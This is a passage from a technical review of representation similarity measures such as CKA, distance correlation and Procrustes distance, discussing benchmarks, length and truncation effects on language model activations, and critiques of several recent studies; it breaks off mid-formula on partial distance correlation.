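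In a version of the two-cube test, MKA stayed constant and fairly high as the groups moved apart, while RBF CKA fell. MKA also gave a high score to two curved sheets with different shapes but the same neighbourhoods. Its results depended little on k. On a benchmark of several tests for similarity measures, MKA had the best average rank for image models, but CKA was clearly better for language models.

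MKA is robust because it ignores long distances, but researchers sometimes want to compare those distances. If truncation moved all complaints much closer to all letters of praise without changing any document's nearest neighbours, MKA would barely change, even though a large part of the original arrangement would be lost.

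## Tests against known layer matches and network behaviour

Altering activations by hand shows how CKA and dCor can mislead, but not how well they work on ordinary trained networks. Benchmarks test this using problems with a known answer, such as which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, every benchmark depends on an assumption about it, and the results are unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

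### Matching layers between separately trained networks

In their 2019 paper on CKA, Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position. They excluded the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

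The researchers repeated the test with ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers to match, and they recorded activations at four points in each sublayer. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. For transformers, it gives the range over the four points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
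| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance a linear function of the other layer can predict.

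On the convolutional networks, SVCCA did best of the CCA measures but was only slightly better than guessing. On the transformers, every measure did far better than guessing, and linear CKA did worse than ordinary CCA at three of the four points. The number of inputs relative to features may explain much of the difference. The first convolutional layers had 16,384 features (16 at each of 1,024 image positions), and the researchers compared them across 50,000 images. The transformers had far fewer features, and the researchers compared them across 75,804 tokens, which made the comparison much easier for CCA.

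The transformer results also show how invariance affects accuracy. Two recording points lie before and after a step that multiplies each feature by its own learned factor. CCA is invariant to this rescaling, so its accuracy was 87.8% at both points. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, so the relative sizes of the features helped to identify the sublayer, even across separately trained networks.

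Normalisation also mattered. Linear HSIC, the unnormalised numerator of linear CKA, matched only 22.2% of the convolutional layers, presumably because layers with large activations get high values whichever layer they are compared with.

Layer matching tests only the order of the scores. A measure that gave 0.90 to the correct layer and 0.89 to every other one would pass, so the test doesn't establish how high a score must be for two layers to count as similar.

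Kornblith and colleagues also compared CKA with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on each layer. They deepened a network by repeating its layers. The version with eight times as many layers was less accurate than the original (91.3% against 93.9%), and more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one as measured by CKA. The probe results were consistent with this, as accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

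### Similar early layers with different filters

Two layers can have high CKA without having learned the same features. Davari and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on correct labels, classifiers that had memorised random labels, and untrained ones. CKA between their early layers was high, although the filters in those layers were very different.

A likely reason is that early layers are only a few operations away from the pixels. Even random filters largely preserve which images resemble each other, so the early layers of any two networks have much the same pattern of similarities between images.

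Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image datasets had similar early layers, and that these layers were much less similar to those of untrained networks. To check whether training made two networks alike, one can compute the same score for untrained networks of the same architecture. Shuffling the rows of one network's activation matrix doesn't isolate the effect of training, because it also destroys the similarity that comes from the images.

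### Using probes to test sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged measures by whether they track what networks can do. In terms they borrowed from statistics, a measure is *sensitive* if it responds to changes that affect a network's function, and *specific* if it stays the same under changes that don't. They measured function by the accuracy of linear probes and the accuracy of whole models on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data.

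They began with two informal tests on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 features. The first compared copies trained from different random starts, whose corresponding layers should be similar. Projection-weighted CCA failed this specificity test, because it placed layer 7 of one copy closer to every other layer of the same copy than to layer 7 of the other copy. Linear CKA did much better, placing layer 7 of the other copy closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same copy.

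The second test deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest. A probe then tried to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Ding and colleagues treated the deletion as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than two random starts typically are from each other. The results for the last layer were:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
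|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Before any deletion, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time linear CKA detected the change, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The formula for linear CKA explains this. If Y is X without its smallest components, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix of X, then

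linear CKA = √(sum of λᵢ² over the components kept / sum of λᵢ² over all components)

Suppose a layer has 768 principal components and the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k. Deleting the smallest 97% of the components leaves 23, which hold only 52% of the variance. Linear CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.99.

It also fits the link Harvey and colleagues found between linear CKA and linear readouts, because the readout for one target, such as sentiment, can fail while the average over random targets barely changes.

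### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* measures how closely one representation can be laid over another by rotating or reflecting it. Ding and colleagues centre both matrices, scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1, and find the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the remaining squared difference:

distance = minimum over Q of ‖Y − XQ‖² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖*

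Here ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance is 0 when the two clouds of points have the same shape and 2 when no feature of one correlates with any feature of the other. If one matrix has fewer columns, adding columns of zeros makes the sizes match.

Procrustes distance has the same invariances as linear CKA, but it gives less weight to the largest components. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of YᵀX, while Procrustes distance uses the singular values themselves. When Y is X without its smallest components, the distance becomes

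2 − 2√(share of the variance kept)

In the example with 23 components left, this is 0.56, more than a quarter of the way to the maximum.

Harvey and colleagues showed that Procrustes distance is also linked to decoding, because it sets an upper limit on the average distance between the best linear readouts of two representations.

### Rank correlations with accuracy

For their main benchmarks, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations and used the most accurate one in each set as a reference. They then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if distance and accuracy difference rank the representations identically and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

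| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: random start and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: random start and layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: random start and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
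| Smaller BERT: random start and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Smaller BERT: random start and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image classifier: random start and layer | Probe: 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image classifier: random start and layer | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Image classifier: random start | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

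Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance because it was always close to the best measure. On average, it scored slightly higher than CKA for language (0.58 against 0.56) and the same for images. CKA had the highest correlations when the layer varied, but it was clearly worse when the researchers deleted components. Projection-weighted CCA has no results for images because there were more features than inputs.

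The fine-tuning result is more surprising, because similarity scores computed only from activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted which models would differ on misleading ones. All 100 models in that row started from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on pairs with misleading word overlap ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The correlation for CKA was 0.46, so the score for any two models is a weak predictor of how differently they will behave.

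Of the 30,480 examples in the benchmarks, 26,600 are in the row for corrupted images, which reuses 100 networks across 14 layers and 19 types of corruption. No measure worked on that row. The total is therefore a poor guide to how precise the other rows are.

A difference in accuracy is also a crude measure of behaviour, since two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different inputs. Ding and colleagues didn't test dCor, which should be somewhat more sensitive to small components because it doesn't square distances.

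### Six tests in ReSi

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested both CKA and dCor, along with 22 other measures. Their benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven datasets in three domains: language models, image classifiers, and graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations. Six tests define what a good measure should find:

| Test | What the researchers compared | What the similarity score should do |
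|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten models that differ only in their random seeds | Fall as the difference in accuracy grows |
| Output difference | The same ten models | Fall as the difference in individual predictions grows |
| Random labels | Groups of models trained with different shares of random labels | Be higher within groups than between them |
| Shortcuts | Groups trained with a clue that gave away the label more or less often | Be higher within groups than between them |
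| Augmentation | Groups trained on data with different amounts of distortion | Be higher within groups than between them |
| Layer order | Layers of the same model | Fall as the layers get further apart |

Each group had five models. In the image version of the shortcut test, the clue was a small dot, with a different colour for each class. For BERT, it was an extra token before the sentence. The researchers recorded activations on test inputs with random clues, so that models relying on the clue would respond differently from the others.

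Klabunde and colleagues measured each group's accuracy to check that training had the intended effect, and they dropped groups that were too hard to tell apart. Except in the layer-order test, they used only the last hidden layer, because the model's predictions come directly from it.

The three group tests rank all pairs of models by similarity and use the area under the precision-recall curve as the score. The score is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. With three groups of five, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so a random ranking would score about 0.29. The other tests use Spearman's rank correlation, with the sign chosen so that higher is better.

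ReSi calculates squared dCor under the name DistCorr. Squaring does not affect the results, because all the tests depend only on the order of the scores.

### How CKA and distance correlation ranked

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the 24 measures on every combination of test, dataset and architecture, then ordered them by median rank. Linear CKA came first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. dCor was the only measure in the top three in every domain, coming second for language and images and third for graphs. The researchers recommend CKA or dCor for language models. For images they prefer Jaccard similarity, which measures how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both representations.

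The overall ranks hide a lot of variation. The next table gives scores for one example from each domain: a graph network (GraphSAGE) on the Flickr dataset, BERT on film reviews, and an image classifier (ResNet18) on 100 ImageNet classes. The number in brackets is the rank among the 24 measures, with tied measures sharing the best rank.

| Test | Graph: CKA | Graph: dCor | BERT: CKA | BERT: dCor | Images: CKA | Images: dCor |
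|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.27 (10) | 0.42 (1) | −0.06 (10) | −0.10 (14) | 0.36 (1) | 0.31 (2) |
| Output difference | 0.58 (4) | 0.43 (9) | 0.48 (7) | 0.51 (3) | 0.30 (3) | 0.26 (5) |
| Random labels | 0.66 (6) | 0.43 (14) | 0.59 (7) | 0.59 (7) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.38 (13) | 0.39 (11) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Augmentation | 0.75 (11) | 0.79 (8) | 0.61 (2) | 0.62 (1) | 0.90 (5) | 0.83 (7) |
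| Layer order | 0.89 (14) | 0.99 (6) | 0.96 (8) | 0.98 (6) | 0.87 (5) | 0.97 (1) |

CKA and dCor usually pass and fail the same tests, as expected of two versions of the same calculation. Both separated the shortcut groups perfectly for the graph network and the image classifier, but were not far above chance for BERT. A high score between two BERT models would therefore have been poor evidence that they relied on the same shortcut.

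The correlations with accuracy look much weaker across more models. Khandait and Gerken list them for all seven image architectures on the ImageNet classes, and ResNet18 is the most favourable case for both measures. The average over the seven is 0.01 for CKA and −0.01 for dCor. The average correlation with differences in output is about 0.07 for both.

The measures track output differences better in language models. Across three models and two datasets, the average correlation is 0.34 for CKA and 0.41 for dCor, and dCor's is higher in all six cases. The margins are mostly small, and each correlation comes from a limited number of models, so this is only modest evidence that dCor is better.

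Correlations with accuracy can be weak even when a similarity measure works well. Models that differ only in their random seeds often have very similar accuracies, so much of the difference in accuracy may be noise. Ten models also provide only 45 pairs, and these aren't independent because each model appears in nine of them.

The group tests depend on a different assumption, that models in the same group resemble one another, which is doubtful for random labels. In the graph version, each of the five models in a group got its own random labels. Models that have memorised different labels have no obvious reason to be similar, so a low similarity score may be correct but still count against the measure. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge more generally that they can't fully control what models learn, and that two models with identical behaviour may work differently inside.

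The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice between CKA and dCor. With random labels, both measures scored 1.00 for all three graph architectures tested on a large citation network. On Cora, a much smaller citation network, neither scored above 0.44 for any architecture.

All six tests compare different models, or different layers of one model, on the same inputs. None keeps the model fixed and changes the inputs, as truncating documents does. A high rank in ReSi is therefore only indirect evidence that a measure would detect the effects of truncation.

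### Combining several layers

Khandait and Gerken tried to improve CKA and dCor with ideas from diffusion geometry, which describes data through random walks between nearby points. They scale each double-centred table down and add 1/n to every entry, so that no entry is negative and each row adds up to 1. The entries can then be used as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another. These changes don't affect CKA or dCor, because centring removes the added constant and normalisation removes the scaling.

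Khandait and Gerken's multi-scale version compares walks of several steps by raising the table to a power t. The rows and columns of a centred table add up to zero, so the added constant drops out again, leaving the centred table raised to the power t. For linear CKA, this raises every eigenvalue to the same power, so with two steps the largest components dominate even more than in ordinary CKA. They weight the two-step score by one third and the ordinary score by two thirds, and most results are close to the ordinary ones. For ResNet18, the correlation with accuracy differences rose from 0.36 to 0.38.

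The BERT result in the shortcut test is hard to explain this way. Multi-scale CKA scored 1.00 and ordinary CKA 0.38, although ordinary CKA makes up two thirds of the multi-scale score. A difference in the experimental set-up seems a more likely cause of the gap than the remaining third of the score.

The other version multiplies the tables from several layers of a model to get one table for the whole model. On film reviews, this raised the correlation between CKA and accuracy differences from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, it raised the correlation between dCor and output differences from 0.57 to 0.74. But for ALBERT, a variant of BERT, the correlation between CKA and accuracy differences fell from 0.66 to 0.14. On the other language dataset, the multi-layer scores correlated less strongly with accuracy differences than the ordinary scores did for all three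 models.

Khandait and Gerken also chose different layers for different tests. For BERT, they used five layers spread through the model to predict accuracy differences, but only the last two to predict output differences. They don't describe using separate data to choose the layers, so some of the improvement may come from choosing layers that happened to work.

Khandait and Gerken's results on the hardest language tasks from Ding and colleagues avoid this problem, because they used all eight layers of the model. Multi-layer CKA had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy differences on antonyms, compared with 0.23 for ordinary CKA. On numerical reasoning, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.12. (Khandait and Gerken appear to have swapped the labels of the two types of correlation in their table.) The figures for ordinary CKA are averages of eight correlations, one per layer. Averaging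 the eight CKA scores for each pair of models before computing a single correlation would show whether the improvement comes from the random walks or simply from using more layers.

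## Studies of shortened, lengthened and altered inputs

A limited literature search found no study that reports CKA or dCor between full and truncated versions of the same documents. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put an instruction before a query, changed one phrase in a sentence or lengthened a conversation. The meaning of the scores depends heavily on which activations the researchers compared.

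### What truncation changes in a transformer

Most current language models are causal transformers, in which the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. Cutting off the end of a document therefore leaves the activations at the remaining tokens unchanged, apart from rounding errors. If a researcher compares the activations at token 100 of every full document with those at token 100 of its truncated version, CKA and dCor are 1 at every layer of every causal model.

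This score of 1 is a useful test of the software, but it is not evidence of a robust representation. A score clearly below 1 means something has gone wrong, perhaps in the tokenisation or the order of the rows.

Cutting off the start of an input removes earlier context from the remaining tokens. It may also change their position numbers, so that token 301 becomes token 1. In a model that adds a learned vector for each position, renumbering changes the activations even if the deleted text was irrelevant. Models that encode only the distance between tokens largely avoid this effect. Running the truncated text with its original position numbers separates the effect of renumbering from that of lost context. In many models, the first token often has very large activations, and after the cut a different token occupies that position.

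In bidirectional models such as BERT, every token's activations depend on the text on both sides, so any cut can change all of them.

| Part removed | Remaining tokens in a causal model | Remaining tokens in a bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| End | Stay the same | Can all change |
| Middle | Stay the same before the cut, can change after it | Can all change |
| Start | Can all change | Can all change |

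### Choosing tokens, averages and layers

Comparing the last token of each version avoids the automatic score of 1, but those tokens usually differ, because a full document normally ends with a full stop and one cut at a fixed length can stop mid-sentence. One remedy is to add the same short ending to both versions, such as "The topic of this text is", and record the activations at its last token.

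Gupta and Shenk (2026) used a similar control in *Time in the Residual Stream*. They studied how seven language models represent time spans, using pairs of sentences that differed in one phrase. In one pair, a household should put money into emergency savings "this afternoon" or "in five years". All of the roughly 7,500 pairs with an explicit time phrase ended in a full stop, and they recorded activations at the final token.

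The two versions shared nearly all their words, yet linear CKA between them was low in the first layers and peaked around the middle third of the network. In a second set of pairs, the time span was only implied by an activity, such as paying seasonal bills or planning an estate. For these pairs, CKA started high, dropped and levelled off at a moderate value. Either set could appear more similar depending on the layer examined, so it is safer to report every layer or to choose one before seeing the scores.

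Averaging over all tokens causes a different problem, because the average for the full document includes the tokens that survive truncation. Suppose a researcher keeps the first fraction f of each document, the model is causal, and all tokens vary independently of one another. If C is the covariance matrix of the full-document averages, the truncated averages have covariance C / f, because they average over fewer tokens. The covariance between the two sets of averages is C. In the population,

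linear CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖C‖ × ‖C‖ / f) = f

Keeping half of each document gives a CKA of 0.5, even though the two halves are unrelated, and keeping 90% gives 0.9.

An ordinary permutation baseline doesn't reveal the effect of this overlap, because shuffling the rows removes the overlap along with any other relation between the representations. A more suitable baseline would keep the overlap by averaging each document's first-half activations with the second-half activations of another document, then comparing the result with the first-half average. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds this baseline would reflect a relation between the two halves. One could also compare the first-half average directly with the second-half average, since the two have no tokens in common.

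Averages also vary more when documents are short. If tokens are independent, the random part of an average has 16 times as much variance over 25 tokens as over 400. The shortest documents can therefore lie furthest from the centre and dominate the score. Truncation increases this variance because it shortens every document.

Clipping extreme values first can limit their influence. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, which also compares representations of different but paired inputs, clips activations at the 95th percentile of absolute feature values and scales every vector to length 1 before computing debiased CKA. The effect of clipping depends on the orientation of the axes, but this is less of a concern when inputs are truncated, because the columns of the two matrices correspond.

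### When the rows are not paired

A comparison of full and truncated documents can accidentally pair the wrong rows. Programs often sort texts by length to batch them efficiently, and truncation changes the lengths, so the two sets may end up in different orders. A filter that drops very short texts may remove some truncated documents but none of the full ones. If each row represents a token and the first 300 tokens are missing, row 17 of the truncated matrix corresponds to row 317 of the full one.

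Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, provide a rare test of CKA without pairing. They wanted to measure how much a new dataset differs from the one a network was trained on, using networks that estimate heart rate from videos of faces. They trained networks on 21 datasets, tested each network on the other datasets, and checked whether three measures based on CKA correlated with the error in estimated heart rate.

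| What they compared | Paired rows? | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| One network's activations on two datasets | No | −0.125 |
| Two networks' activations on the same dataset | Yes | −0.896 |
| One network's layer-by-layer CKA map on each dataset | Yes, within each map | 0.781 |

The first two measures are similarities, so a good one should have a strongly negative correlation. The third is a difference between two maps, so its correlation should be positive.

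The first measure failed because clip 17 of one dataset was unrelated to clip 17 of the other. Vance and Flynn attribute the failure to incidental mismatches between videos, such as different phases of the pulse. Extreme differences still showed up, for example when someone had projected pulsating light onto the subjects' faces.

The third measure could also work for truncated documents whose pairing is lost. A researcher would compute CKA between every two layers on the full documents, do the same on the truncated ones, and average the absolute differences between the two maps. This shows whether the layers relate to one another in the same way. It doesn't show whether individual documents keep their places, because the maps would stay the same if all the documents swapped places in the same way in every layer.

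### Short and long conversations

Some studies match rows by category rather than by individual input. *Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that process both speech and other sounds. Each test conversation began with a turn containing a background sound from one of ten classes, such as rain or a car horn, and ended with a question about that sound. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on these questions fell from 70% in two-turn conversations to 56% in 16-turn ones.

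The researchers used linear CKA to compare final-token activations from long conversations where the model answered wrongly with those from long conversations where it answered correctly and from short conversations. They formed up to 80 pairs for each comparison, and the conversations in each pair shared only the class of background sound. Averaged over layers 6 to 20, the failed long conversations had higher CKA with the short conversations than with the successful long ones, by 0.054 for four turns, 0.055 for eight and 0.067 for 16.

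Xiao and colleagues conclude that in failed cases the model partly falls back into the way it processes short conversations. The gaps are weak evidence for this. They have no confidence intervals, and each is a difference between two scores with different reference sets, so the chance levels may differ too. With 80 pairs, suppose the failed and short conversations have participation ratios of 20 and the successful ones have 12. The average plain CKA over all shuffles is then 0.25 between failed and short conversations and 0.20 between failed and successful ones, a gap of 0.057 before rounding, without any real difference in alignment. The gaps also don't measure how closely the successful long conversations resemble the short ones. If they resemble them as closely as the failed ones do, resembling a short conversation has little to do with failure.

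(The formula for CKA printed in the paper takes the norm of the entry-by-entry products instead of their sum. This would not normally give 1 for identical representations, so it is probably a slip.)

Xiao and colleagues also trained a probe on layer 25. It identified the background sound in 48% of the failed 16-turn conversations, against 10% for guessing, so the activations still carried some information about the sound. They then replaced the final token's activations in failed conversations with those from successful long conversations about the same sound, and accuracy rose from 13% to 75%. Activations from a conversation with a different sound raised it only to 17%, and those from another failed conversation with the same sound raised it to 22%. These replacements show that the final token's activations largely determine the answer, which a similarity score cannot show.

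### Length effects in cosine similarity and CKA

Many researchers compare two texts by averaging each one's token activations and taking the cosine of the angle between the averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, showed that this cosine depends on length. Activations in language models tend to have a large component in common, so each token's vector can be written as a shared mean plus variation of its own. Averaging over more tokens shrinks the variation and leaves the mean. Let s be the average squared length of the variation divided by the squared length of the mean. For unrelated texts of m and n tokens,

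average cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + s / m)(1 + s / n))

In the simulation, s was about 41. At that value, two unrelated texts would have a cosine of about 0.71 if each had 100 tokens and about 0.91 if each had 400. Truncating texts could therefore lower the cosine between them without changing what the model represents.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had reported that code models represent other languages in a Python-like way. For each problem, they measured how much closer Python was to the other languages than the other languages were to each other. They tried to predict this difference from the ratio of the shortest to the longest solution and two other properties of the code.

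| Measure, in CodeLlama-7B | Share of variance explained | Standardised coefficient for length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of averaged activations | 72% | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient | 30% | +0.51 |
| Linear CKA | 13% | −0.37 |

The length effect changes sign between cosine and CKA, so the conclusion depends on the measure. Mitra and Kumar attribute the cosine result to Python's short solutions, which they say inflate its similarity to other languages. But shorter texts have lower cosines under their formula, so short solutions should lower Python's similarity. The positive coefficient is consistent with the formula, because Python's disadvantage disappears as the lengths become equal.

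The CKA result is harder to interpret. CKA needs the same number of rows in both matrices, but programs of different lengths have different numbers of tokens, so Mitra and Kumar kept only tokens that appeared in both programs and required at least three per pair. Each score therefore describes how a few shared tokens are arranged within one pair of programs, rather than how the 164 problems are arranged relative to one another. With three rows, n − 1 is 2 and the participation ratio is at least 1, so plain CKA averages at least 0.5 over all shuffles. Mitra and Kumar computed the cosine from every token, so the CKA and cosine results differ in both measure and data.

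The calculation also appears to have been nonstandard. The RV coefficient is another name for linear CKA and should have given identical results. The formula printed for CKA has no centring step, and Mitra and Kumar describe linear CKA as sensitive to translation, which is true only without centring. They also describe it as invariant to all invertible linear maps, which is false. Without centring, the large shared mean gives almost any two sets of activations a score close to 1. That could explain why Mistral-7B scored 0.9997 on English sentences and their French or German translations, which the researchers take as evidence of nearly complete convergence between languages.

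The recommendation to use CKA whenever lengths vary doesn't directly apply when each row represents a document. Centring removes the shared mean that drives the cosine effect, but if each row is an average over tokens, shorter documents still have noisier rows, so the score still depends on length.

Recording only the final token instead of an average doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. Mitra and Kumar used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare captions of varying length with a fixed image of random noise. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity when they used the end-of-text token, and less than 1% when they used an average.

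### Shifts that a similarity score cannot detect

A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's query, lengthens an input at its start. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 language models on 100 queries, both without a system prompt and with each of 20 different ones. For every query, they computed linear CKA between the activations at the query's tokens with and without the prompt, then averaged over the queries. They counted a layer as affected if its average was below 0.95.

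The share of affected layers ranged from 3.6% in the smallest model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B, and it also depended on the kind of instruction. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that assigned a persona affected 50% of layers on average, prompts about the format of the answer 45%, safety instructions 7%, and minimal prompts 5%. Length doesn't explain the difference between persona and safety prompts, which averaged 13.8 and 15.0 tokens.

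As a baseline, CKA under identical prompts averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold of 0.95 is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the baseline, not about 300 as the paper states. Either way, random variation alone is unlikely to push a layer below the threshold.

Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. But CKA would not detect one plausible way such an instruction could work. The instruction might add the same vector to the activations at every token of a query. CKA would then stay at 1, but if later layers respond to the direction of that vector, the shift could still turn an answer into a refusal. Usama and Chang cite earlier research which found that a single direction in activation space controls refusal. Their own probes could identify the kind of prompt at every layer, including layers where CKA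 was high.

The same problem affects Usama and Chang's comparison of safety instructions with a prompt telling the model that it has no restrictions. The two prompts' CKA profiles across layers had a correlation of 0.997, and they infer that both prompts use nearly identical pathways. But CKA with the no-prompt baseline measures only how much the arrangement of the tokens changed, so two prompts could have identical profiles even if they moved the activations by equal amounts in opposite directions.

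The choice of queries may also have affected the results. They covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, and a safety instruction has little effect on responses when no query asks for anything dangerous. A persona, by contrast, can change the wording of every answer. Across the 17 models, the share of affected layers had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the change in the wording of the responses. This is good evidence that CKA tracks large changes in style, but it doesn't test whether CKA detects a change from answering to refusing.

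Usama and Chang also derived a limit on how far a small change can lower CKA. Let r be the total squared change in the centred activations, divided by their total squared size, and let PR be the participation ratio. For small changes, their result can be written as

1 − linear CKA ≤ 2r√PR, approximately

If PR is 20 and the activations typically move by 5% of their length, r is 0.0025 and CKA can't fall much below 0.98. The largest possible drop depends on the square of the movement, so halving the movement divides it by four. Usama and Chang take this as support for using CKA to measure the size of a change, but the inequality implies only that the activations moved if CKA is well below 1. It doesn't imply that they stayed still if CKA is 1.

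### Measuring the movement directly

Since one network produced both matrices, a researcher can also compare each document's full and truncated vectors directly. Suppose truncation does nothing except apply one of the following changes to every vector:

| Change | CKA and dCor | Cosine | Cosine after centring each matrix | Distance between matched vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector | 1 | Usually below 1 | 1 | Above 0 |
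| Rotate all vectors in the same way | 1 | Usually below 1 | Usually below 1 | Above 0 |
| Double all vectors | 1 | 1 | 1 | Above 0 |

A large shared mean can keep plain cosine near 1 even for unrelated documents. Centring fixes this but also removes any shift common to all the documents. The centred cosine is therefore worth reporting together with the distance between the two versions' mean vectors, divided by the typical length of a centred vector.

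*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained copies of three language models on clean data and on data with wrong labels, spelling mistakes or grammatical errors. It compared the clean and noisy copies at every layer, using both linear CKA and centred cosine similarity. The paper explains that it used both because a pure rotation would lower the cosine but leave CKA near 1.

The two measures broadly agreed. Both generally fell most in the later layers and under wrong labels, so the study didn't find a rotation of that kind. The lowest CKA between copies trained on clean data with different random seeds was 0.890, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise. The cosine was centred, as CKA is, so neither measure would have detected a common shift.

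The study then split the test examples by whether noisy training had changed the model's answer. For Qwen2 with 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, CKA at the last layer was 0.260 for examples whose answers changed and 0.612 for the rest. Even the examples with unchanged answers scored far below 0.890, so a substantial change in geometry didn't always alter the output. The same split would be useful with truncated documents. In any such split, the two groups can differ in size and in their mix of topics or labels, and either difference can affect CKA.

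Replacing activations tests their effect on behaviour more directly than any of these measures. For example, one could copy the activations from a truncated document into the model's run on the full document and see whether the output changes. Usama and Chang did something similar with ten coding queries per model, running each model with a system prompt but replacing the activations at certain layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the amount of code in the answer more than replacing the five with the highest.

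### Removing the similarity of the inputs

A full document and its first half usually share a topic, author, style and many words. As in the early layers of image classifiers, similarity that comes from the inputs can make CKA and dCor high even if the model does nothing to preserve its representation.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect of input similarity with 20 small photographs and the first layer of an image classifier. Two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have had more in common than the scrambled pair.

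Their remedy, deconfounded CKA, starts with a table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs and subtracts as much of it as possible from each network's table K:

K* = K − αK⁰, where α = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

This is ordinary linear regression of one table on the other, with K* as the residual. K* may have negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel can't have, so Cui and colleagues remove them and rescale the rest. They then compute CKA between the two adjusted tables. In the example, the scrambled networks' score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained networks' score from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

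The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish 50 pairs of networks trained on two different image collections from pairs of random networks. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they could distinguish all 50 pairs with deconfounded CKA. With ordinary CKA, they could distinguish none or 28%, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, they could distinguish no more than 4% with either version, so the adjustment helped only in the early part of the network.

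Cui and colleagues gave both networks the same inputs, so applying deconfounded CKA to truncation would extend their method. Full and truncated documents have different input similarity tables. One could subtract each version's own table, or subtract the truncated documents' table from both. The second option is better if the concern is that the remaining words alone produce the high score. One would also have to choose how to measure input similarity for text, for instance by comparing word counts or averaged input word embeddings.

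### Partial distance correlation

Partial distance correlation does a similar job with distances. It measures how far X and Y agree after removing what each has in common with a third set of measurements, Z. For truncated documents, Z could hold the word counts of the remaining text, with one row per document. Székely and Rizzo define it from the three distance tables after the debiased form of centring, here called A, B and C. Write A·B for the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by n(n − 3). The parts of A and B unrelated to C are

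A* = A − (A·C / C·C) C and B* = B − (B·C / C·C) C

and the partial distance correlation is the cosine between them:

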